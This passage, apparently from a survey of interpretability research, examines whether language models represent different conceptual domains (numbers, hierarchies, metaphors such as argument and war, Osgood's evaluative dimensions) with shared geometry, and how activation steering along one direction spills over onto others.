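Substituting the temperature direction for the attitude direction also fails. Adding (4, 0) to hostile gives (4, 1), and if later layers read attitude from the second number, the model still represents the person as equally hostile. But a quarter turn changes (4, 0) into (0, 4), and adding that to hostile gives (0, 5), which is loving. The temperature direction would work on attitudes if something rotated it first, so whether the two domains affect each other in practice depends on whether the model contains such a rotation.

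The tests can also disagree in the opposite way, with a cosine of 1 but a lower rank correlation. Suppose hostile, polite and loving were at (1, 2), (4, 2) and (5, 2). The direction from hostile to loving would be (4, 0), the same as from freezing to hot, so the cosine would be 1. But the distances would be 3 from hostile to polite, 1 from polite to loving, and 4 from hostile to loving. Two ranks would swap, making Σd² equal to 2 and reducing the rank correlation to 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

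Three concepts are too few to test whether two domains share geometry. When three points lie in order along a line, the distance between the two ends is always the longest. Only the order of the two shorter distances can differ between domains, and it will match by chance about half the time. Researchers therefore need more concepts and a baseline in which they shuffle which concept in one domain corresponds to which in the other.

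### Same arrangement, separate subspaces

Numbers make a good first test because people use the same ones for many purposes. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) wrote sentences that use the numbers from one to nine in different tasks. In "I have a total of 3 apples", 3 is a quantity, while in "The number after two is three", it is a place in a sequence. Other sentences involved arithmetic, comparison, or whether a number is odd or prime. They recorded the activations for the numbers in four models: the older BERT and GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on mathematics.

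The arrangement of the numbers hardly changed from task to task. After Procrustes analysis, the remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when Hu and colleagues shuffled which number was which. Numbers close in value were also close in activation space, and the similarity between two numbers depended on their ratio, as it does when people compare numbers.

The tasks mostly used different subspaces. In the mathematical model, the main dimensions of one task usually accounted for less than 20 per cent of the variation in another. The overlap was higher for closely related tasks, at 36 to 42 per cent between naming the next number and naming the previous one. Hu and colleagues also searched each pair of tasks for weighted combinations of dimensions that rose and fell together, and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 for most pairs. They conclude that a linear transformation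 can largely turn one task's representation into another's. The low Procrustes mismatch is better evidence for this than the correlations, because a search over many dimensions with few examples can find high correlations even in unrelated data.

Within the mathematical model, the odd–even direction was at 88.8° to the direction for size, almost a right angle. The prime–composite direction was at 68.8° to the size direction, a cosine of about 0.36. This overlap has a basis in arithmetic, since composite numbers become more common as numbers get larger. Two directions can therefore overlap because the properties they represent are correlated.

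Every task in this study used the same nine numbers, so each number had an obvious counterpart in the other tasks. Concepts from different domains usually have no obvious counterpart. For example, no animal clearly corresponds to Japan. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, which compares hierarchies in five domains: locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. In the location hierarchy, Tokyo is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia. In the person hierarchy, Babe Ruth is a baseball player, and a baseball player is an athlete.

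For each domain and level, the paper estimates a linear map from a model's activation for a child concept, such as Tokyo, to its later activation for the parent, Japan. Running the map backwards gives a direction for "part of Japan". The paper uses these directions to read a new concept's parent from its activation, and to try to change the parent by steering. One steering test subtracts "part of France" from the activation for Paris, adds "part of Germany", and checks whether the model now considers Germany more likely than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, reading succeeded 75 per cent of the time and steering 56 per cent. Random changes of the same length succeeded 0.14 per cent of the time.

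When Sakata and colleagues estimated the map in one domain and applied it in another, reading still worked fairly well for many pairs of domains. Steering became much less effective, and for some pairs it almost never worked. The steering subspaces also overlapped less between domains than within them. The information that a probe can read across domains evidently differs from the information that most affects the model's answers. A researcher who only trained probes would have missed this difference and could easily have concluded that the five domains share one representation of hierarchy.

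Sakata and colleagues used persistent homology to compare arrangements without matching individual concepts. This method treats each concept as a point, expands a ball around every point, and records the ball sizes at which separate groups merge and loops appear or vanish. Two domains with similar records have similarly shaped clouds of points. The distance between the records of two hierarchical domains averaged 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline such as ordinary text or random points. Sakata and colleagues conclude that models represent hierarchies in separate subspaces with a similar internal organisation.

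That is a looser kind of shared arrangement than the one Hu and colleagues found for numbers. The method records how clusters join but not which concept belongs to which cluster, so two family trees of similar shape could match even if no individual in one had a natural counterpart in the other. A match can therefore show that two domains have a common form, but not which change in one would correspond to a given change in the other.

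Within a single domain, by contrast, changing one concept can change others because of how they are organised. Sakata and colleagues steered the same model to place the city of Tiberias in Morocco instead of Israel. The model then rated Northern Africa as a more likely location than Western Asia, and Africa as more likely than Asia, although nobody had edited those relations. Across such location edits, the expected change occurred in 56 per cent of cases two levels up and 63 per cent three levels up. When two domains match only in form, training has no comparable way to carry a change from one to the other.

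### Moving between subspaces

In the worked example, a temperature direction could change attitudes only after a rotation. Xu and colleagues tried something similar with a reverse-dictionary task, in which a model sees several descriptions paired with words, then has to supply the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave the right word 75 per cent of the time after one example and 88 per cent after 24. The researchers found a subspace in which the concepts kept nearly the same arrangement from layer to layer, starting at the model's middle layers. With more examples, the arrangement also became more similar between prompts that used different examples.

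Removing the subspace made the model's answers worse. At the most sensitive layers, the log-probability of the right word fell by more than 1, so its probability dropped to less than 37 per cent of its original value. The model could still partly do the task, so it must have other ways to reach the answer. In the opposite test, Xu and colleagues kept only the part of the activation inside the subspace, and performance stayed close to normal at most layers. The subspace therefore holds most of what the model needs for the task.

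The researchers next tested whether the difference between two concepts in one prompt could be used in another prompt with different examples. They first learned a rotation from one prompt's subspace to the other's, using a separate set of concepts, and then applied it to the difference. The rotated difference shifted the model's answer towards the intended concept almost as strongly as a difference from the same prompt, and far more strongly than a random subspace did. This suggests that differences can be used interchangeably between contexts when researchers supply the rotation. The experiment does not show that a temperature difference could stand in for a moral one, because all the concepts came from the same collection of everyday objects.

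Sometimes a model performs the rotation itself. In old emails, court rulings and other texts with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line will break. This requires tracking how many characters the current line has so far and how many the earlier lines had. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model represents each count along a curve that twists through a few dimensions, with nearby numbers at nearby points. In its ordinary activations, the two curves are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 even at their best-matching points.

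The model compares the character count with the line width using attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one table of numbers and each earlier token's activation by another. The more closely the results agree, the more information the head takes from that earlier token. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose tables rotate the character-count curve onto the line-width curve, which raises the cosine to nearly 1. The rotation includes a small offset, so the match is best when the count is slightly below the width, near the end of the line. A random head from the same layer produced almost no match between the curves.

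The model then combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If both lay along the same direction, two more letters of space and a word two letters longer could have the same effect on the activation, and later layers could not tell them apart. The model therefore aligns two quantities at one stage and separates two at another, depending on what the next calculation requires.

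### Why domains might share geometry, and why they might not

Domains may share geometry because this saves dimensions, but that does not explain why the largest overlaps should be between domains that people also connect. Claude 3.5 Haiku could represent each of 150 character counts in its own dimension, but six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between their average activations. This causes some interference, because counts that are far apart also overlap slightly. Using one scale for several domains would save even more dimensions. However, a model has many nearly perpendicular directions available, so crowding would mostly produce small, haphazard overlaps.

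Regularities in word co-occurrence are a better explanation for that. Texts mention Monday with Tuesday more often than with Thursday, and how often two days appear together depends mostly on the gap between them. The same is true of months. According to Singh and Chopra, Karkada and colleagues (2026) argue that this symmetry explains why models arrange days and months in circles. If so, days and months would both form circles even if no sentence mentioned both, and nothing would place the two circles in the same plane. A shared direction requires another link. Words that people use for both temperature and affection, such as "warm", could pull the directions for the two together during training.

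Domains could also come to share geometry because a model needs to compare them with little computation. Attention heads compare activations by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, which works only if the two quantities are aligned. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a single straight line would not be enough, because multiplying two positions on a line gives a number that keeps growing as either increases, with no peak where they match. Two curves, however, can be rotated until matching points give the largest result. In the line-breaking heads this alignment is temporary, since the rotation happens within the head and the stored curves remain apart. The need for comparison therefore favours arrangements that a simple rotation can align, but it does not require the domains to share a direction permanently.

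The main argument against sharing is interference. If one direction represented both temperature and affection, a model could not easily represent a loving parent with cold hands, because the two facts would require opposite values along that direction. Hu and colleagues give this as the reason number tasks occupy separate subspaces, and they cite earlier research in which neural circuits gradually rotated sensory information into a separate subspace for memory. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not force two tasks into the same subspace to see whether performance suffered. Interference should matter least where two properties usually go together, as a number's size and its being composite do, because one is then a fair guide to the other.

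Each of these pressures favours different outcomes for different pairs of domains. Together, they make two domains more likely to share an arrangement than a direction, because a shared arrangement allows comparison without forcing the domains to interfere with each other. The number and hierarchy studies fit this, although neither included domains that people connect through metaphor.

### Similarity between models

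All four relations hold between domains inside one model, whereas *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) concerns similarity between different models. It proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as the shadows of one underlying world. As evidence, the paper reports that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more similar.

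Two models can arrange all their concepts identically without sharing geometry across domains, for example if both represent temperature at right angles to affection. One model could also use the same direction for both domains while another used separate directions. Taking the cosine between directions from different models would be meaningless, because the first number in one model's activations has no particular connection with the first number in the other's. Researchers have to compare how each model arranges its concepts, or first learn a mapping between the models.

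Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 language models from six families. They put each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and then in sentences about, for example, feelings or typical situations, and measured how far and in which direction the word's activation moved. No single direction accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in these movements, but the pattern was similar across models, and the relations between movements in one model helped predict how other words moved in another. They also found that word co-occurrence statistics could not fully account for the similarity between models' concepts.

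Similarity scores can also be high when two representations share nothing. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes. Some measures rise with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 40-layer models give 1,600 pairs, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores will be higher than a typical one.

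Gröger and colleagues shuffled which item corresponds to which, repeated the entire search many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the growing agreement on overall geometry largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on the exact distances between them. The researchers proposed the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

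You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that this comparison had changed both the scale and the type of information measured. The local measure recorded which items were neighbours, while the global measures depended on numerical distances. To separate the two changes, they built the shortest network of links joining all the items in each model and counted the links the two networks shared. This measure covers the whole set of items but ignores the lengths of the links. More capable models agreed more on it, even after correction for chance. When they also required the lengths to match closely, agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened, both for near neighbours and for the whole network.

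On this evidence, different models' representations are more alike in which concepts are close together than in the exact distances between them. If the same is true of domains within one model, comparing neighbours may reveal a shared arrangement even where comparing exact distances shows little similarity. The correction for chance applies here too, so anyone who searches every layer for the best match between two domains has to repeat the search on shuffled concepts before treating the match as real.

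## Whether models arrange metaphorically linked domains alike

Cowley and colleagues ran the most direct test of domains that people link through metaphor. They examined whether a model arranges concepts from argument the same way as concepts from war, and repeated the test for ideas and food, and for importance and size.

### Comparing changes within each domain

Cowley and colleagues first built steering vectors in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, one for each concept. For "attack", they used 72 requests that asked for a short piece of writing and mentioned neither war nor argument. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered each request twice, once with a military attack in the scene and once with nothing from war. The steering vector was the difference between Gemma's mean activations on the two sets of answers, scaled to length 1.

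The answers used every concept literally. An attack was an armed assault, and digestion happened in the body. The instructions given to Gemini ruled out similes, and phrases such as "a half-baked idea" never appeared. A match between war and argument would therefore have to come mainly from Gemma's earlier training, which included many figurative uses of the same words.

A concept's vector reflects everything about the concept, and most of that has no counterpart in the other domain. To isolate the relevant part, Cowley and colleagues worked with "moves", the differences between two concepts x and y in the same domain:

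m = v_y − v_x

For example, the move from icy water to boiling water mainly reflects the change in heat. The corresponding move among Celsius temperatures is from 1 °C to 100 °C.

They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between every pair of moves within each domain and put the distances in a matrix with one row and one column per move. They compared the two domains' matrices using Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if moves that are similar to each other in one domain have counterparts that are similar to each other in the other.

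Suppose cold, warm and boiling water are at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 3), while 8, 35 and 100 °C are at (−1, 1), (−1, 3) and (−3, 3). The moves from cold to warm and from warm to boiling are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at a right angle, so the cosine distance between them is 1. The moves from 8 to 35 °C and from 35 to 100 °C are (0, 2) and (−2, 0), which are also a distance of 1 apart. In both domains, the move from the lowest to the highest temperature is 0.29 from each of the other two moves, so the two distance matrices are identical. But the moves from cold to warm and from 8 to 35 °C have a cosine of 0, so the domains do not share a direction.

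Two moves that start or end at the same concept tend to be similar in any domain, so even a wrong pairing of concepts usually gives a positive correlation. To allow for this, Cowley and colleagues shuffled the pairing, rebuilt the matrix and recomputed the correlation, up to 5,000 times. A match passed if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as high.

### Water and temperature

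The 18 words and phrases for water ranged from ice, hail and snow to boiling water and steam. Cowley and colleagues assigned each a rough temperature in advance and paired the word or phrase with the vector for that number of degrees. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures did not mention water.

At layer 10, the rank correlation between the two arrangements was 0.62. Shuffled pairings averaged 0.31, and 5 per cent exceeded 0.41. The correlation was also 0.62 with Fahrenheit temperatures. Corresponding moves in the two domains were nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine of 0.07 in Celsius and 0.08 in Fahrenheit. Even within a domain, moves from colder to warmer had mean cosines of only 0.16 to 0.24, so neither domain had one dominant "warmer" direction. The 20 most active component features for boiling water included none of the top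 20 for 100 °C.

The match was already present at layer 0, the earliest they measured, where the correlation was 0.56 and the shuffled mean was 0.34. Little of the model's processing can have contributed to it. Part of the match may come from how people write temperatures, since Celsius values below zero have a minus sign and the two highest in the set have three digits. However, the Fahrenheit values were all positive and matched slightly better at layer 0, at 0.60, so minus signs cannot be the whole explanation.

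### Three metaphors and five professions

Cowley and colleagues chose the word pairs for the metaphors by hand. They matched "attack" with "criticise", "surrender" with "concede", and "ceasefire" with "agree to disagree". Among the food words, they matched "digest" with "comprehend" and "stale" with "unoriginal". The size words ranged from "microscopic", paired with "trivial", to "colossal", paired with "momentous".

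All three metaphors passed at all four layers tested in Gemma. The researchers then repeated the work in OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B, which have about 32 billion parameters, compared with Gemma's 2 billion. In the table, the cosines are for corresponding moves at Gemma's layer 10, and the last three columns give the number of layers at which each metaphor passed.

| Domains | Pairs of concepts | Mean cosine | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
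|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and Celsius | 18 | 0.07 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Importance and size | 9 | 0.23 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Argument and war | 11 | 0.12 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ideas and food | 12 | 0.11 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The metaphors' cosines are small but higher than expected by chance. For importance and size, 95 per cent of shuffled pairings had cosines below 0.12, about half the observed value. The metaphorically linked domains therefore share a little of their direction as well as their arrangement. The replication is good evidence that the result is not peculiar to Gemma, but the result could still depend on the texts, because all three models processed the same ones, written by Gemini.

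The result for ideas and food is fragile. At Gemma's layer 10, it disappeared when the researchers removed a single pair, "swallow" and "accept", which had failed to steer the model. Argument and war still passed at every layer after they removed the weakest 30 per cent of pairs. Cowley and colleagues mainly attribute this to low statistical power, yet ideas and food had more pairs than either of the other metaphors. When they compared the metaphors at 9 or 10 pairs each, argument and war still did better, so the match itself is probably weaker for ideas and food.

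The findings also depend on comparing moves. When Cowley and colleagues compared the concept vectors directly, importance and size still passed at every layer in Gemma, but the other two metaphors passed at none. They infer that the match lies mostly in the differences that the metaphor concerns. This inference is plausible, and it implies that whole concepts from war and argument need not be arranged alike.

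Cowley and colleagues matched six roles across medicine, law, dentistry, real estate and teaching. For example, a doctor treats a patient in a clinic much as a lawyer represents a client at a law firm. Surprisingly, given how clear these parallels are, only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions passed: medicine with dentistry, and law with teaching. All ten pairs had high correlations, from 0.77 to 0.92, but shuffling the roles often gave correlations about as high.

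The researchers suspect that the professions are too close together for the test. Vectors from different professions had a mean cosine of 0.76, not far below the 0.87 within a profession, so other similarities may have hidden the pattern of roles. With only six roles, the test also has little power. Corresponding moves pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.36, and all ten pairs scored above chance. The professions shared directions more clearly than the metaphors did, but they mostly failed the test of arrangement.

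### Any two ordered scales might match

Importance and size both run from less to more, which could be enough to make their arrangements similar. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B places digits and size adjectives roughly in order, and months less clearly. Each set had its own axis, and the cosines between axes stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Singh also trained very small models to compare neighbouring items in a hidden order, such as A with B and B with C. The models arranged the items in order along a line and could then compare items far apart.

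Those small models involved no metaphor, so order alone can give a set of concepts this shape. Pairing two ordered scales correctly could then beat shuffled pairings even if nobody thinks of one scale in terms of the other. Cowley and colleagues did not compare importance with an unrelated scale such as age. In this one experiment, they also told Gemini each word's nearest neighbours on its own scale, which may have strengthened the order in both sets of texts.

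The objection is weaker for argument and war, because their concepts do not form a scale. Another possible reason these pairs match is that their meanings overlap, whether or not anyone understands arguments through war. Surrendering and conceding are both ways of giving in, and "defend" and "strategy" are ordinary words in both domains.

### The same word in literal and metaphorical use

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) directly studied figurative language in Microsoft's Phi-2. For the word "cold", one passage described ice in a bucket and ended "The temperature was", and another described a reception at a party and ended "The atmosphere was". Tuomi subtracted the activation at one ending from that at the other and listed the words the difference favoured.

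The metaphorical passages led to different words for each adjective: "tense" and "mood" for cold, "sarcastic" for sharp, "gifted" for bright and "gloomy" for heavy. Tuomi then added the literal direction for cold to the passage about a sharp review. The model continued "The tone was" with "below zero", whereas a general marker of literal speech should have moved the passage towards literal sharpness, as of a blade. The directions for cold and heavy, which both lead to emotion, had a cosine of 0.58, while the direction for bright had cosines of 0.14 or less with the other three.

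These directions may not come only from the adjectives, because "temperature" and "atmosphere" would make different continuations likely even in passages that mention nothing cold. Tuomi also limits the conclusion to four words in one model.

Other researchers have found a more general marker of metaphor. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked models to label sentences as literal or metaphoric. They trained a subspace on adjectives from eight source domains, including temperature, taste and texture, so that changing an activation within it would reverse the label. In Llama 3.1 8B, this general subspace reversed more labels in every domain than a subspace trained on that domain alone. For depth, it reversed 91 per cent of labels, compared with 34 per cent for the depth-only subspace. The general subspace had more training data, which explains part of its advantage,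 but with equal amounts in Gemma 2 9B it still did at least as well in six of the eight domains. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, report that a single direction for concreteness helps separate literal from figurative nouns in four families of models.

A model can have both a general marker for metaphor and links between particular domains. The marker is enough to label sentences as metaphorical or literal, but continuing a passage about a cold reception requires words about mood. Because a general marker would not link coldness to unfriendliness in particular, finding one is little evidence of which domains share structure.

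Tuomi suggests that a metaphorical use is roughly the literal use plus a fixed offset towards the target domain:

h(metaphorical) ≈ h(literal) + v(source → target)

If the same offset applied to both "cold" and "warm", subtracting one from the other would cancel it, and the direction from cold to warm would be the same for welcomes as for water. Cowley and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions, but they used different words in each domain, so their result is compatible with this. However, the offset is harder to reverse for some words than for others. "Heavy" kept its figurative sense even when Tuomi applied the literal direction at double strength.

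### Borrowing or parallel structure

The matches that Cowley and colleagues found are what Murphy would expect if the domains merely have similar structure. Their correlation is symmetric, so it cannot show that argument depends on war. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the model uses the matching arrangement, and that showing this would require tracing its internal calculations.

Models do not necessarily use the orderly geometry in their representations. The models in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) arranged durations and distances in a regular way but did no better than chance when asked to compare them. That test mixed units, such as minutes and hours, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the magnitudes.

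A model could have learned the matches from text without any borrowing. *Why is the sunny side always up?* (Goodhew, McGaw and Kidd, 2014) found that how often a word occurs with words for up and down predicts how reading it shifts people's attention up or down. "Dream", for example, draws attention upwards although dreams have no height. Such patterns are available to a model trained only on text.

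Training a small model from scratch on text that never applies war words to arguments could separate the explanations. If the model still represented argument and war alike, similarity between the domains would be enough to explain the match. If the match vanished, it must have come from figurative language.

### A test for moral metaphors

No study appears to have run this kind of test on a moral metaphor such as GOOD IS UP. The closest study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), compares moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty with one another rather than with a physical domain.

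The method of Cowley and colleagues would work here with some changes. A researcher would choose perhaps 20 literal concepts of height, from a mine to a mountain top, and 20 moral concepts, from cruelty to heroism. People who did not know the purpose would rate each list separately, and the researcher would pair the concepts by rank to avoid handpicking pairs that fit the metaphor. The researcher would also have to exclude words that belong to both domains, such as "upright" and "lofty".

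The researcher would need the cosine between corresponding moves as well as the correlation between matrices, because the correlation could barely distinguish GOOD IS UP from GOOD IS DOWN. Pairing heroism with the mine and cruelty with the mountain top would reverse every move in one domain, but reversing two moves leaves the angle between them unchanged. If the scale were roughly symmetrical about its middle, the wrong pairing would therefore produce about as high a correlation as the right one. GOOD IS UP predicts that the cosine will be positive.

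Three controls would deal with the main rival explanations:

- **Other ordered scales.** Morality should match height better than it matches age or temperature. Otherwise, the result could reflect order alone.
- **Goodness that is not moral.** If height matches tasty food or fine weather just as well, morality may be linked to height only because it is one kind of goodness. Cho and colleagues offer a model for separating the two. They took 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and varied the grammar of each sentence or the price of an object in the background. A researcher could vary height in the same way, setting each action in a cellar, on a street or on a roof.
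- **Default ends of scales.** *The unity of sense and mind*, a review of such links in people, lists experiments in which the association between positive words and height weakened when the usual frequencies of the two ends were reversed. Depth would be a useful comparison, since "deep" is the default term but points down. If default ends explain the link, good should go with deep, whereas GOOD IS UP predicts the opposite.

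The last stage would be to change the model's representation of height while it judged an action, and its representation of morality while it judged a height. Changes along a random direction and a general good–bad direction would serve as comparisons. If only the change to height had an effect, the result would fit Lakoff's theory, and training about physical height could in principle alter the model's moral judgements. If both changes had an effect, that would suggest the two domains share a representation.

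## The good-bad axis that many concepts share

People may associate height with virtue only because they think well of both. In that case, the two domains share only a rating of good or bad, and people don't use the structure of one to think about the other. The same could be true of warmth and affection, or of dirt and guilt. Psychologists were measuring such ratings two decades before Lakoff and Johnson wrote about metaphor, and a language model could easily learn them from text.

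### The semantic differential

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire that measures what people associate with a word. Each question is a scale between two opposites, such as warm–cold, soft–hard or ugly–beautiful, and people mark where the word belongs. They have to answer even when the scale does not literally apply, so they might rate "thief" as rather hard and "peace" as rather soft.

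The answers overlap a great deal. From a word's position on a few scales, a researcher can roughly predict its position on dozens of others. According to Kozlowski and colleagues, three factors summarise people's ratings with surprisingly little loss of information:

- evaluation, from good to bad;
- potency, from strong to weak;
- activity, from active to passive.

The same three dimensions emerged in many countries and cultural groups, and evaluation may vary the least of the three. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compares English, Polish and French, and reports that the direction from unpleasant to pleasant, which psychologists call valence, differs less between the languages than the directions for arousal and dominance do. The similarity was clearest between English and Polish.

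A shared good-bad rating could also explain part of the match that Cowley and colleagues found between war and argument. Attacking and criticising are both unpleasant, while a ceasefire and an agreement to disagree both bring relief. But the rating is only one number per concept, so it cannot distinguish concepts that people consider equally bad, such as an ambush and a siege, and cannot explain any finer correspondence between the domains.

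### The same dimensions in language models

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for Osgood's factors in Google's Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They compared the models with a survey of 1,750 Americans in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. They kept 28 scales and the 301 words that the models treat as single tokens.

The directions come from the embedding matrix, the table that gives every token its list of numbers before the first layer. Each direction is the average difference between the embeddings in ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful". The cosine between a word's embedding and a direction served as the model's rating of the word on that scale.

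The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The relations between scales matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.82 across all pairs of scales. When people's ratings on two scales rose and fell together, the model's usually did too.

Ratings on two scales can rise and fall together even if the scales' directions are at right angles, because the words being rated may vary in both ways. For example, a list of kittens and daggers would make soft–hard and kind–cruel look related in any space. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore also compared the directions themselves. Many pairs had cosines below 0.05, but a large share had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, several times what random directions would typically give. The cosines correlated at 0.76 with the survey's correlations, so the overlaps follow people's associations and are not just a result of crowding.

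If the 28 scales were unrelated, any three principal components would account for about 11 per cent of the variation. The first three accounted for 40 to 55 per cent. In all three models, the first component ran from good to bad. The second had blank–colourful and bland–savoury as its main scales, and the researchers describe it as vibrancy; it did not match potency. The third was close to activity, with excited–calm and fast–slow among its main scales.

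Steering usually happens in later layers, where the overlap might have disappeared. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the work at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, with 360 words and 32 scales. They averaged each word's activations over four prompts, such as a request to define it. At these layers, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.3 to just over 0.8.

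The first three components of the 32 directions explained more than 45 per cent of their variation in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger one, compared with about 9 per cent for unrelated directions. The subspace they span closely matched the survey's, but only the good–bad component corresponded well to its human counterpart. The other two lined up only after the researchers rotated the subspace. Models therefore reproduce evaluation more reliably than Osgood's other two factors.

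Cosines also offer a way to separate a shared rating from a metaphorical link. Let a and b be two directions of length 1, such as soft–hard and kind–cruel, and let g be the good–bad direction. Each can be split into a part along g and a remainder at a right angle to g, written a′ and b′. Then

cos(a, b) = cos(a, g) × cos(b, g) + a′ · b′

Suppose the soft–hard and kind–cruel scales have cosines of 0.4 and 0.5 with good–bad. If goodness is all they share, the parts of the two scales that don't lie along good–bad are at right angles to each other, and the cosine between the scales should be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the measured cosine is 0.3, a third of the overlap must come from something else, possibly a metaphor linking softness with kindness.

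### Why a push along one direction moves another

The same algebra explains off-target effects. Let h be the activation for some word. Its reading on b is h · b. Steering along a with strength α changes the activation to h + αa, so the new reading is

(h + αa) · b = h · b + α(a · b) = h · b + α cos(a, b)

The last step holds because both directions have length 1. The reading on a itself rises by α, so the ratio of the side effect to the intended effect equals the cosine, whatever the word and however strong the push.

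This result concerns readings, and a model's answers need not follow them. The answers did follow them in the experiment described earlier, in which making "winter" more beautiful also made it kinder. Kozlowski and colleagues scaled the beautiful–ugly direction to 35 per cent of the length of the word's vector, added it to that vector, and then restored the vector's original length. They asked the model about winter with ten pairs of opposites like "kind" and "cruel", in both orders, and averaged the probabilities.

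In the smallest model, the most closely aligned scales shifted each other's answers by about 10 percentage points, averaged over all the words. The effects were smaller in the two larger models, but in all three they grew roughly linearly with the cosine between the scales.

Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same relationship in the middle layers. They steered only where the rated word appeared in the prompt, so the steering could not directly force the next word. Steering "piano" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects were far weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were also weaker, by a factor of about ten. The researchers infer that the larger model is harder to steer in general and that its concepts are no more independent.

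If readings were all that mattered, a developer could cancel a side effect by changing the direction of the push. In the earlier toy model, beautiful–ugly is (3, 4) and kind–cruel is (4, 3). A push along (−3, 4) is at a right angle to kind–cruel, so it makes a word more beautiful without making it kinder. Only 28 per cent of the push's length lies along beautiful–ugly, so it has to be about 3.6 times as long as a direct push. If the cosine between the two axes were 0.3, which is more typical of real models, the push would need to be only 5 per cent longer than a direct one.

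*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) extends this correction to several values at once, using a table of the overlaps between their directions. The correction is exact for readings but only approximate for the text a model writes, because later layers do more than add up readings.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered two Gemma-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B towards behaviours such as thoroughness and concision, while another model scored every response on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour had a side effect on the other in between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs they tested. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in these effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23 per cent.

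One reason is that a cosine is the same in both directions, whereas side effects often are not. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure can predict both effects. Among pairs with a significant effect in each direction, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

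The main pattern in the side effects was a range from elaborate to terse responses. It accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation and was also unrelated to goodness.

These results limit the cosine rule but don't contradict the earlier results. Kozlowski and his co-authors changed a single word's representation and asked what the model associated with that word. Ong and colleagues pushed the activation at every token and judged whole responses, so each push passed through many layers and each altered word influenced the next. When they estimated how the later layers would change a push, they correctly predicted the sign of 68 to 78 per cent of the side effects they flagged as major. The geometry is therefore still informative, but a single cosine at one layer leaves out too much of it.

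Some side effects of steering may come from the method used, in addition to any overlap between the concepts. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) illustrates how adding a direction can make an unrelated word such as "friend" more likely. Its alternative, dual steering, changes the target concept while disturbing all other probabilities as little as possible.

### Moral value and other kinds of good

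To test whether models distinguish moral, grammatical and monetary value, Cho and colleagues wrote sentences in which these vary independently. They wrote each of 17 actions at four levels of grammar, from no errors to four or more. At the worst level, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." A second set of 68 sentences varied the value of a background object instead. For example, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe.

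Two separate groups of 67 people rated the first set, one for morality and the other for grammar, on scales from −10 to 10. The correlation between the morality and grammar ratings was only 0.05. The mangled kidney sentence, for example, averaged 8.66 for morality and −7.00 for grammar.

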